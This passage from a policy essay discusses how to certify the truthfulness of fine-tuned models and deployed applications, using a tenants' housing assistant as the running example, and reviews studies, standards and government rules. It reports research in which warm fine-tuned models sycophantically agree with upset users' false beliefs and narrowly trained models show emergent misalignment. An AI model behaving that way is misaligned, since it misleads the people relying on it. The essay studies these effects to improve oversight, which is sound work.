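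The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. When the user stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the original model corrects the mistake while the warm one sympathises and agrees. This result matters for the tenants' assistant because people who ask for help with an eviction are often upset and often have the law slightly wrong.

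Standard tests mostly missed the damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A certifier who reran only these tests would have let four of the five warm models keep their certificates.

Ibrahim and colleagues blame the warmth itself, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and added a version that kept the original replies. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled their test tasks, with replies that were either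 uniformly warm or varied in tone by subject. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Before training | General chats, original tone | General chats, warm | Task-like examples, warm | Task-like examples, varied tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

Training on ordinary chats did as much harm as training on warm ones, while training on examples similar to the test did much less. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from a mismatch between the training data and the later task. The two studies' controls aren't quite comparable, since Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the cold replies to be concise and used mostly larger models and a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also drew the task-like examples from the training portions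 of datasets chosen to match their tests, which probably helped limit the harm.

The dispute affects which derivatives a certifier should suspect. If warmth is the cause, the certifier can ask about tone. If mismatch is the cause, almost any fine-tuning could do damage, and the certifier has to ask how closely the training data resemble what users will type. Even the direction of a change is hard to predict. On MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on neutral chats raised Qwen3's score from 31% to 63% and lowered DeepSeek's from 68% to 42%.

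### Teaching a model new facts

The tenants' firm fine-tuned its model for knowledge of housing law as well as tone, and teaching a model facts has its own side effects. Most later work builds on an early study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues. They varied how many of the training examples contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it became proportionally more likely to invent answers.

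Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for remedies. They trained a model on 8,000 questions it had always answered correctly and 8,000 it had never answered correctly, all about people, places and works. They then measured the damage on other questions that it had always answered correctly and that were left out of training. The figures below are for a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and the larger models they tried showed the same pattern.

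| Training | New facts learned | Held-back facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |
| Only the attention layers trained | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, known and new facts | Within 1.5 points of ordinary | About 91% |

Attention layers relate words to one another, and training only those layers taught the model the question-and-answer format but almost no facts. Self-distillation keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty that grows as the new model's predicted probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. The model can still learn new facts this way, but it must do so without changing much else.

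The damage was to related facts. After Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that an invented city with a plausible name was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random strings of characters as names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If this carries over to law, teaching a model a new notice period for one kind of tenancy would be most likely to damage what it knows about other kinds.

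Other experiments also show that fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the original effect. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Gemma model for factual recall cut its accuracy from 16.7% to 8.5%. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary training lowered a Qwen model's TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points, while a gentler method lowered it by 2.6 points and taught the task almost as well.

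Fine-tuning can also make a model more accurate. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions. Its accuracy on held-back facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with ordinary training, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and to 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers. Two firms could therefore use identical examples and end up on opposite sides of the base model's score, and a certifier who read only the training data would miss the difference.

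### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training examples don't cover. Ibrahim and colleagues describe work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice made illegal recommendations and expressed disturbing views in unrelated conversations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this effect, known as emergent misalignment, is broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A certifier might one day use such signals to choose test questions, but would still need to test the fine-tuned model.

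A firm with good intentions is unlikely to train on insecure code, but it might well train on replies that another AI model wrote. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with users can pass from one model to another through neutral-looking preference data, which pair a preferred reply with a rejected one. The tenants' firm could read every example in such a set without finding the problem.

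### Public derivatives compared with their base models

Laboratory experiments could exaggerate the problem if working developers take more care than experimenters do. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven public models fine-tuned for science with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts, without looking anything up, and then listed references. The support score below reflects how many of a paragraph's claims are backed up by a survey article on the concept, with a penalty for short answers. The citation score reflects how many of the listed references exist.

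| Base model → scientific derivative | Support score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
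| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

All seven derivatives were worse at citing real papers. Support for their claims fell clearly in the four Qwen pairs and barely changed in the two Tulu pairs. OpenScholar's fell slightly on this measure. On a second measure, which checks claims against web searches, it rose from 0.604 to 0.629. The scientific models used more assertive language than the general ones, although they assigned lower probabilities to their own words.

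The citation result is more reliable than the support score. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked 115 references by hand, the automatic check was right 90% of the time. The support score agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only modestly with one another about which claims were factual. A certifier should give little weight to a two-point change in such a score.

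Results for medical derivatives are just as mixed. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a Llama model fine-tuned for medicine, did worse than its general counterpart on medical jargon and was more overconfident. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that one measure of UltraMedical's unsafe answers to dangerous medical requests rose from 1.6 to 61.2, while another medical derivative reached only 4.8. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, and several other medical derivatives were less safe.

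Most of these medical results concern safety, but the same difficulty applies to accuracy. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) finds that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge. *SafeTune* (2026), a library for auditing fine-tuned models, recommends measuring each deployed version, because the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how far a model has drifted.

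### Why the simple rules fall short

A fine-tuned model should not inherit its base model's certificate by default. Training that looks harmless often makes a model less accurate, and scores on the usual benchmarks can stay flat while this happens. Users have the best chance of noticing, but they see one answer at a time and have no base model to compare it with.

Automatic lapse avoids that problem and is easy to administer, since nobody has to judge whether a change was important. But a firm that used self-distillation and lost no accuracy would pay for the same new assessment as one that damaged its model. Exempting small changes wouldn't help much. EU guidance makes whoever modifies a general-purpose model its new provider once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Two epochs of training on 1,617 conversations, enough to raise errors by 7 points, use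 far less compute than that.

It is still better to start by having the certificate lapse automatically when a model is fine-tuned, because a missing certificate misleads nobody. The remaining question is whether a firm could regain it for less than the price of a full assessment.

### How the EU's Code of Practice reuses an assessment

EU rules for the most advanced models already contain a form of inheritance on evidence, in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter concerns what the Commission calls a small number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15. The tenants' firm will never use it, but it is a useful draft of an inheritance rule.

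The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, sets out the conditions in an appendix. A developer needs a "safe reference model". Either that model has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this if the developer built the model or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

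A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk under these conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On short, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
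- No known difference between the models, and no other evidence, suggests a material increase in risk.

The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It can then skip evaluation by independent outsiders and does not have to give them free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report update. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish summaries. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

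### What a truthfulness version would have to show

The Code's benchmark condition is unsuitable for truthfulness because it treats a less capable model as a safer one. That makes sense if the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon. But a derivative that has lost half of its base model's knowledge would score lower on general ability and pass easily, while telling users more falsehoods. A truthfulness version would have to require that the derivative's falsehood rate be no higher than the base model's and that it not answer many fewer questions.

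It should also drop the exemption for older models, since a fine-tuned model can't inherit a certificate from a model that nobody tested. The condition about knowing the reference model needs work too. A firm that rents a model can't inspect its weights, so the certifier would need the large developer to confirm which version the firm started from and keep that version available for comparison.

Short general benchmarks are inadequate evidence, given what happened with the warm models. The certifier should put the same questions to the base model and the derivative, including some with the features that exposed the damage, such as a worried user or a mistaken belief. The Code's condition about new kinds of harm could become a requirement to describe where the answers in the training data came from, what tone they take and which facts they teach.

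No finite test can show that two falsehood rates are equal, so the rule must allow a margin. Suppose the derivative wrongly answers 1% of the questions that the base model got right, and corrects an equal number of the base model's mistakes. Then about 540 questions are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a falsehood rate more than one point higher. Ruling out a rise of half a point takes about 2,200 questions. A fresh test of the derivative against the 2% limit takes a little over 500.

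Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model saves little testing, but it can save labour, because reviewers have already judged the base model's answers and need to read only those that changed in substance. The base model's error rate plus the margin by which the fine-tuned model may be worse must also stay within the certified limit. If the base model's rate is 1.5% and the margin is one percentage point, a fine-tuned model with a rate of 2.5% passes the comparison but exceeds a certified limit of 2%.

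Small losses can also add up, since a derivative of a derivative could be slightly worse at every step and still pass each time. The Code appears to guard against this by requiring that the reference model itself has completed the full assessment, apart from the older models it exempts. A truthfulness rule should likewise always compare a derivative with the model the certifier tested.

### The three rules in the tenants' case

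Suppose the base model is certified as having a falsehood rate of 1% on a published set of housing questions. The firm fine-tunes it on 4,000 answers that its own advisers wrote. The answers are friendly in tone, and some explain a reform that Parliament passed after the base model's training ended.

If a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's certificate by default, the firm can cite the certificate on launch day. The model may then wrongly agree with a frightened tenant who writes that she thinks she has only one month to leave. To end the certificate, she would have to show that the fine-tuned model is less truthful than the base model, which takes hundreds of questions and access to both. The firm could check its own logs, but it has no particular reason to.

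Under automatic lapse, a model loses its certificate at the first training run, and the firm gets a new one by passing a test of a little over 500 questions. That is manageable once, but if the firm retrains every month, someone has to judge more than 6,000 answers a year. The firm might stop fine-tuning and ask for a friendly tone in the system prompt instead, which doesn't create a derivative. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warm system prompt can also reduce accuracy, though the drop is smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

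With inheritance on evidence, the firm describes its training data and the certifier compares the two models. The certifier shouldn't compare only total scores, because the base model will get the reform wrong, and the derivative's large gain on those questions could hide losses elsewhere. If the reform changed the notice period for private tenants, the certifier should separately check the rules for lodgers and social housing, where Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest mistakes are most likely. Questions from upset or mistaken tenants also need their own comparison. Each group needs several hundred questions for a one-point margin, so the full comparison could easily cost more than the fresh test.

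The firm could make the comparison easier to pass by leaving the reform out of the training examples and adding the new statute to the assistant's library. The fine-tuning would then teach mostly format and tone, and tenants would get the correct notice period if the search found the statute and the model read it correctly.

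## Certifying the whole application

The tenants' assistant includes a search that has to find the statute, a system prompt, a library, filters and many settings. A fault in any of these can put a false answer on a tenant's screen, but a certificate for the base model or the fine-tuned version doesn't cover the search. To certify the whole application, a certifier tests all the parts together by typing questions into the same box the tenants use. The result is more relevant to tenants than any figure for the model alone, but it applies only to that configuration, which the certifier has to record.

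### What a configuration contains

The configuration is the full list of versions and settings in place on the day of the test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents and sells insurance on them, drew up such a list for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, the system to assess can include model versions, prompts, guardrails, retrieval sources, memory, tools, permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. AIUC adds that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the deployed system is properly controlled. The company discloses that it makes its money from assessing deployed systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view of safety without that financial interest.

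An assistant that only answers questions needs a shorter list than an agent that moves money.

| Part of the tenants' assistant | What the certifier records | A change that could cause false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The dated snapshot, and the base snapshot under it | The large developer retires the snapshot and the firm moves to a newer one |
| System prompt | The full text | Someone adds "be brief and sound confident" |
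| Document library | A frozen copy, with the date of each document | An editor deletes the transitional rules for older tenancies |
| Search settings | How the firm cuts documents into passages, how the search ranks them, and how many passages the model receives | The firm sends the model three passages instead of ten to save money |
| Tools | Each tool and its version, such as a deadline calculator | The calculator starts counting calendar days instead of working days |
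| Filters | The rules that block or rewrite answers | A new rule strips out warnings about exceptions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length | A shorter limit cuts off the qualification at the end of an answer |

A language model chooses each next word from a range of candidates with different probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it chooses an unlikely one. Unless the temperature is very low, the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong answer the next, with nothing else changed. The certifier should therefore ask each question more than once.

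Some firms will regard the system prompt as a trade secret. The certifier can keep the text on file and print only a fingerprint of it on the certificate. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file, and it changes if anyone edits a single character. The same method works for a library of thousands of documents.

### Legal research tools compared with a plain model

Good evidence that these parts matter comes from products much like the tenants' assistant. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions by searching legal databases, and compared them with GPT-4, which had no documents to search. They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test so that they could not be accused of choosing questions the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, others concerned overturned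 cases or disagreements between courts, and 22 contained a false premise.

Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or lacked proper citations. The last column below shows the number of hallucinated answers divided by the number of complete ones.

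| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. This supports testing applications, especially because the Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so a certificate for the model would have misdescribed the product. But part of the improvement came from the tools giving fewer direct answers. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

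The two weaker tools also did badly for different reasons, both of which would appear in a configuration. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by the publisher's own lawyers, which explains why it so often gave no useful answer. Westlaw's tool could search cases and statutes, but it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

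Finding the right document didn't always prevent errors either. Lexis+ AI recited a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited a real case, but in that case the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down. An assistant for tenants could make the same mistake with an eviction rule, and its link would lead to a genuine judgment. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a claim that can be true of the links even when the statements they accompany are false. A certificate needs to specify whether it covers the links or the statements.

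The comparison with GPT-4 has a weakness that bears on system prompts. Magesh and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so that its answers would be comparable with the legal tools', but this left it less room to admit that it didn't know. Some of its errors may come from the instruction and some from the missing library, and the design can't separate them. The sample also leaves a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points around each tool's rate. When a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, the two gradings agreed 85% of the time, which is respectable for legal work but imprecise for enforcing a 2% limit.

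The study shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify exactly what they have tested. The researchers could identify GPT-4 by a dated snapshot, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, but the commercial tools only by the weeks in which they entered their questions. LexisNexis released a "second generation" of its tool soon afterwards, and the results may not apply to it. Magesh and colleagues published the same figures in a journal in 2025, after the products had changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates both Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé, which came out in 2025. The newer tools aren't free of errors. beSpacific reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, although a single brief can't establish the error rate.

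### A later test, with a chatbot that could search

By 2025 the general chatbot also had a search tool, and it was no longer less accurate than the legal products. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

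ChatGPT searches the web by default, whereas GPT-4 in the earlier study answered from memory alone. This probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies used different products, questions and scoring, so their results don't establish a trend. An accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers were false, because graders could give partial credit.

The choice of sources still affected the results. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the latest information, because legal products often search only their own databases. A tenants' firm that limits its assistant to vetted statutes would also get more reliable sources most of the time, but worse answers in the week after a reform.

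The legal products also scored lower on the 14 questions that involved the laws of more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, while ChatGPT's average scores did not differ. Vals AI had told every product which body of law to search, as a lawyer might. Tenants often won't specify this, so a certifier testing their assistant should leave it out of many questions.

Vendors can keep their results out of voluntary tests, a gap that certification would have to close. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The published scores may therefore overstate how well products on the market perform. A certification scheme should at least prevent products that fail from showing its mark.

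### How much the instructions matter

The evidence on system prompts is thinner. The effect of a warm prompt varied in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, as did the effect of a written policy in OpenAI's workplace tests, so a certifier can't look up a fixed effect for a prompt. The effect depends on the model and on whether the prompt rules out a response the model needs, such as saying that the sources disagree.

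A certifier can measure the prompt's effect directly by asking the tenants' assistant the same 500 questions under its current prompt and under a plain one, keeping the rest of the configuration the same. If the assistant gives far fewer false answers under the plain prompt, the firm can fix much of the problem cheaply by changing the prompt.

### Objections to certifying applications

Certifying applications would take fewer tests than the original argument for certifying the model suggested, which was that a thousand firms building on one model would need a thousand tests. Some applications don't need a certificate, such as a recipe chatbot or an assistant whose users are experts who check everything. Many of the others are near copies. If a software company sells the same housing assistant to forty charities, and the charities change only the logo and the opening hours, the certifier can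 test it once and list what each charity may alter.

Document libraries are harder to certify because they need constant updating. The tenants' firm adds new judgments every week, so freezing its library would soon make the assistant less truthful. The certifier can instead test the assistant on a frozen copy and certify a rule for the live library, for example that documents come only from the official statute database and that changes arrive within two working days. Some test questions should concern recently changed laws. For others, the certifier should remove the document containing the answer and check whether the assistant says it found nothing.

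After that, a program can do part of the checking. The certifier knows which section of which statute answers each test question, so the program only has to check whether the search returned that section. It can do this for thousands of questions every night without anybody reading an answer. But it would not detect a false document, which is a good reason to treat an assistant that searches the open web more strictly than one with a single official source.

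Assistants with no fixed purpose are hard to certify as a whole, and the dispute over the legal tools shows that the difficulty arises even for a specialised product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports a complaint from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into primary law, "which is not its intended use". The company has a point, since nobody should fail a product for a job it doesn't offer to do. But a lawyer using the tool had no way to see that these questions were outside its intended use, because it accepted them, and it gave false or misleading answers to about one in six.

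A narrow product can keep its purpose fixed by declining everything else, and the certifier can test whether it does. A general assistant like ChatGPT can't do that, but the certifier could name the topics and settings tested, such as housing questions with web search on, and give a separate rate for each. That would be accurate, but buyers may well remember only that ChatGPT is "certified", so this objection still has some force. The companies that face it at least have the most money and the fullest logs of what people ask.

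Small firms have neither. Magesh and colleagues typed every question into the commercial tools by hand, and they warn that grading legal answers properly is expensive and slow. Suppose a housing lawyer needs 15 minutes to check an answer and its sources. Checking 500 answers would then take 125 hours, or 250 if two lawyers read each one. At £100 an hour, 250 hours would cost £25,000, which could be more than a small advice charity spends on the assistant.

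### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, comes closer than most existing schemes to a truthfulness certificate for an application. It dates from 2025, and AIUC revises it every quarter. Each certificate covers an identified agent, such as a customer-service bot, and the controls address areas including security, privacy, safety and reliability. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, assesses whether a specific deployment operates responsibly. Companies with several agents usually certify their riskiest one first, and the process takes most of them four to eight weeks.

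Two requirements in the July 2026 release deal with hallucination. D001 calls for safeguards such as fact-checking, citations for factual claims, and flags on low-confidence answers. D002 calls for expert third parties to test for hallucinated outputs at least every three months. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy on myctrl.tools, marks D002 as mandatory and lists the required contents of the test report, including the method, findings, and repair deadlines.

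Neither requirement limits how often the agent may be wrong. As the text stands, an assistant that gives false answers to 6% of questions could satisfy both if its owner had safeguards, commissioned the tests and acted on the results. A buyer who wants to know the error rate has to ask for the report behind the certificate, and that report may not include it.

AIUC-1 handles scope better because two of its requirements together create the enforceable boundary that Ask Practical Law AI lacked. C004 requires companies to detect and block requests outside the agent's purpose, and C011 requires outsiders to test this every quarter.

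According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue. Between tests, under requirement E004, the company itself decides which changes need formal approval and names a person to approve them. AIUC's examples include a new model, a material edit to the main prompt, and any change that moves performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. The 10% threshold is far too loose for truthfulness. If an assistant's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, the change would be below the threshold, but its falsehood rate would have risen fivefold.

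The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises other doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and inflated the ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

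AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if agents it had certified caused losses. That is a fair answer for expensive failures, such as an agent issuing thousands of wrong refunds, but a poor one for false statements that each cost somebody a little. A tenant who moves out a month early because of a wrong answer may never learn it was wrong, let alone make a claim.

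### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government has a truthfulness rule for the language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House Office of Management and Budget memo M-26-04, 11 December 2025) carries out an executive order on "woke AI". One of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other concerns political neutrality.

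The memo sorts disclosures into a minimum that agencies must request and extras that they may request.

| What the vendor provides | Status |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, a channel for complaints | Every agency must ask |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy | Optional |
| System prompts, especially on what to do when reliable information is missing or contradictory | Optional |
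| Filters on the model's output | Optional |
| The vendor's own test scores for bias, honesty or accuracy | Optional |
| Any system prompts, fine-tuning, classifiers or filters that a vendor has added to another company's model | Optional |

An agency that asked for everything would hold much of the configuration. The last row is the most useful for a product like the tenants' assistant, because it covers what the firm added to the large developer's model. OMB recognises that resellers often know less than developers, and that what an agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. It advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. In a footnote, it suggests they consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components.

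For truthfulness, though, the rule depends on vendors' own tests. OMB sets no error limit and requires no independent tester. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". For new contracts, however, OMB tells agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

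Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force from that date. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB extends it.

### Composite certificates

Bank card makers have dealt with a version of the cost problem. A smart card combines one company's chip with another's software, and an attacker can target either. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, a laboratory first tests the chip on its own, for instance by trying to read secret keys from its power consumption. The certifier then issues a certificate for the chip. The laboratory also writes a report for whoever evaluates products built on the chip, and the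 manufacturer supplies guidance on what the software must do to keep the chip secure.

When a software company puts its program on that chip, a second laboratory checks that the software follows the guidance, then attacks the finished card. The resulting composite certificate covers the whole card but reuses the chip's test results, so ten software companies can build on one certified chip and each pay only for the second stage.

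Carmakers have a similar arrangement for parts, such as the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe. Under ISO 26262, a supplier that doesn't know which car its part will go into writes down its assumptions about that car. It might assume that another component will cut the power within a certain time if the motor overheats. The carmaker then has to check that each assumption holds in its design. If one doesn't, the carmaker must change the car or have the part reassessed for that use.

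A certifier could attach assumptions of use to a language model in the same way. Suppose the large developer's model has a certificate for its behaviour with documents, based on how often it misreads a passage and how often it invents an answer when the search fails. The assumptions might be that the passages are in English and below a certain length, that the firm uses at least medium reasoning effort, that the system prompt doesn't forbid hedging, and that the search tool returns a clear message when it finds nothing. A firm could check all of these in an afternoon.

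AIUC recommends something similar for banks. It proposes two layers, shared evidence from model providers and an assessment of each bank's own deployment, and neither would replace the other. Providers' certificates "may inform due diligence", in AIUC's words, but they don't show that a particular use is safe.

The analogy with the chip is imperfect. A chip's resistance to attack survives when someone adds software, provided the software follows the guidance. A model's falsehood rate changes with the questions, so the certifier can't carry it over whole. It has to split the rate into pieces and see which ones travel. For an assistant with a library, the simplest split is

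falsehood rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a is the share of false answers when it does, and b is the share when it doesn't. Suppose the model's certificate gives 0.5% for a and 10% for b. If the tenants' search finds the right passage 95% of the time, the forecast is 0.475% + 0.5%, or about 1%. At 80%, it is 0.4% + 2%, or 2.4%, and the assistant fails the 2% limit. The search has to succeed on at least 84% of questions. A program can measure f overnight, so the firm learns whether a full test is worth paying for before any lawyer reads an answer.

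The forecast can still be wrong, because the certifier measured a and b on other documents. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model given the right passage may still answer from its training, particularly where a special rule departs from the general one, and housing law has many such rules. The whole assistant therefore needs its own test, whatever the forecast.

### Reusing results for the tenants' assistant

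Suppose for the moment that the firm uses the large developer's model without fine-tuning it, and that its configuration meets the assumptions.

| Evidence | Reuse the model's result? | Work left for the firm's certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invents an answer when the search fails | Yes | Read 50 answers as a spot check |
| Misreads a passage it receives | Yes | Read 50 answers based on housing statutes |
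| Agrees with a mistaken user | Yes | Read 50 answers |
| Known faults, such as citing repealed laws | As a source of test questions | Add questions that probe each fault |
| Search finds the right section | No | Run an automatic check on thousands of questions |
| Declines questions outside housing law | No | Read 100 answers |
| Falsehood rate of the whole assistant | No | Read a little over 500 answers |

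Without reuse, the first three rows would each need perhaps 500 answers, and the certifier would read about 2,100 in all. With reuse, it reads about 750. At 15 minutes an answer, reuse cuts the work from 525 hours to fewer than 190.

The spot checks are meant to catch a severe drop in truthfulness. Say the model's certificate puts its rate of inventing answers at 3%, and the firm's certifier rejects the reused result if five or more of its 50 answers are inventions. If the firm's prompt has pushed the true rate to 20%, the certifier will reject the result 98% of the time. If the rate has only doubled to 6%, the certifier will miss the increase about four times in five. That is tolerable here because the 500 questions put to the whole assistant give the certifier another chance to detect it.

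Those 500 are also the part that reuse can't remove. They alone support the 2% claim, and reading them takes 125 hours no matter what testing the large developer has paid for. So the composite certificate only partly answers the cost objection. It saves on testing conditions that ordinary questions hardly ever produce, like a search outage, and that a small firm would otherwise probably leave untested. To reduce the remaining cost, firms would have to share an assistant. For example, forty charities with the same configuration and library could split one test.

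In the original example, though, the firm did fine-tune its model, so the developer's results are for a different model from the one tenants use. To reuse those results, the certifier would first have to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, which could cost more than the 500 questions. The firm would do better to drop fine-tuning unless it achieves something that a prompt and a good library can't. Without fine-tuning, the certifier could start from the developer's results and spend the lawyers' time on housing law.

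## Certifying the developer's process

A test of the whole assistant covers one configuration, and the tenants' firm will keep changing the assistant. Reading 500 answers takes a housing lawyer 125 hours, or more than three working weeks. If the firm adjusts its prompt or its search every fortnight, each version will be replaced before the lawyer finishes reading its answers. One alternative is to certify the firm itself by checking how it tests, approves and corrects its product.

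### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has four premises:

- Products change faster than outsiders can test them.
- The organisation that makes them changes more slowly, so an audit of it stays accurate for longer.
- An auditor can recognise a good procedure and find out whether staff follow it.
- A firm that follows a good procedure makes truthful products.

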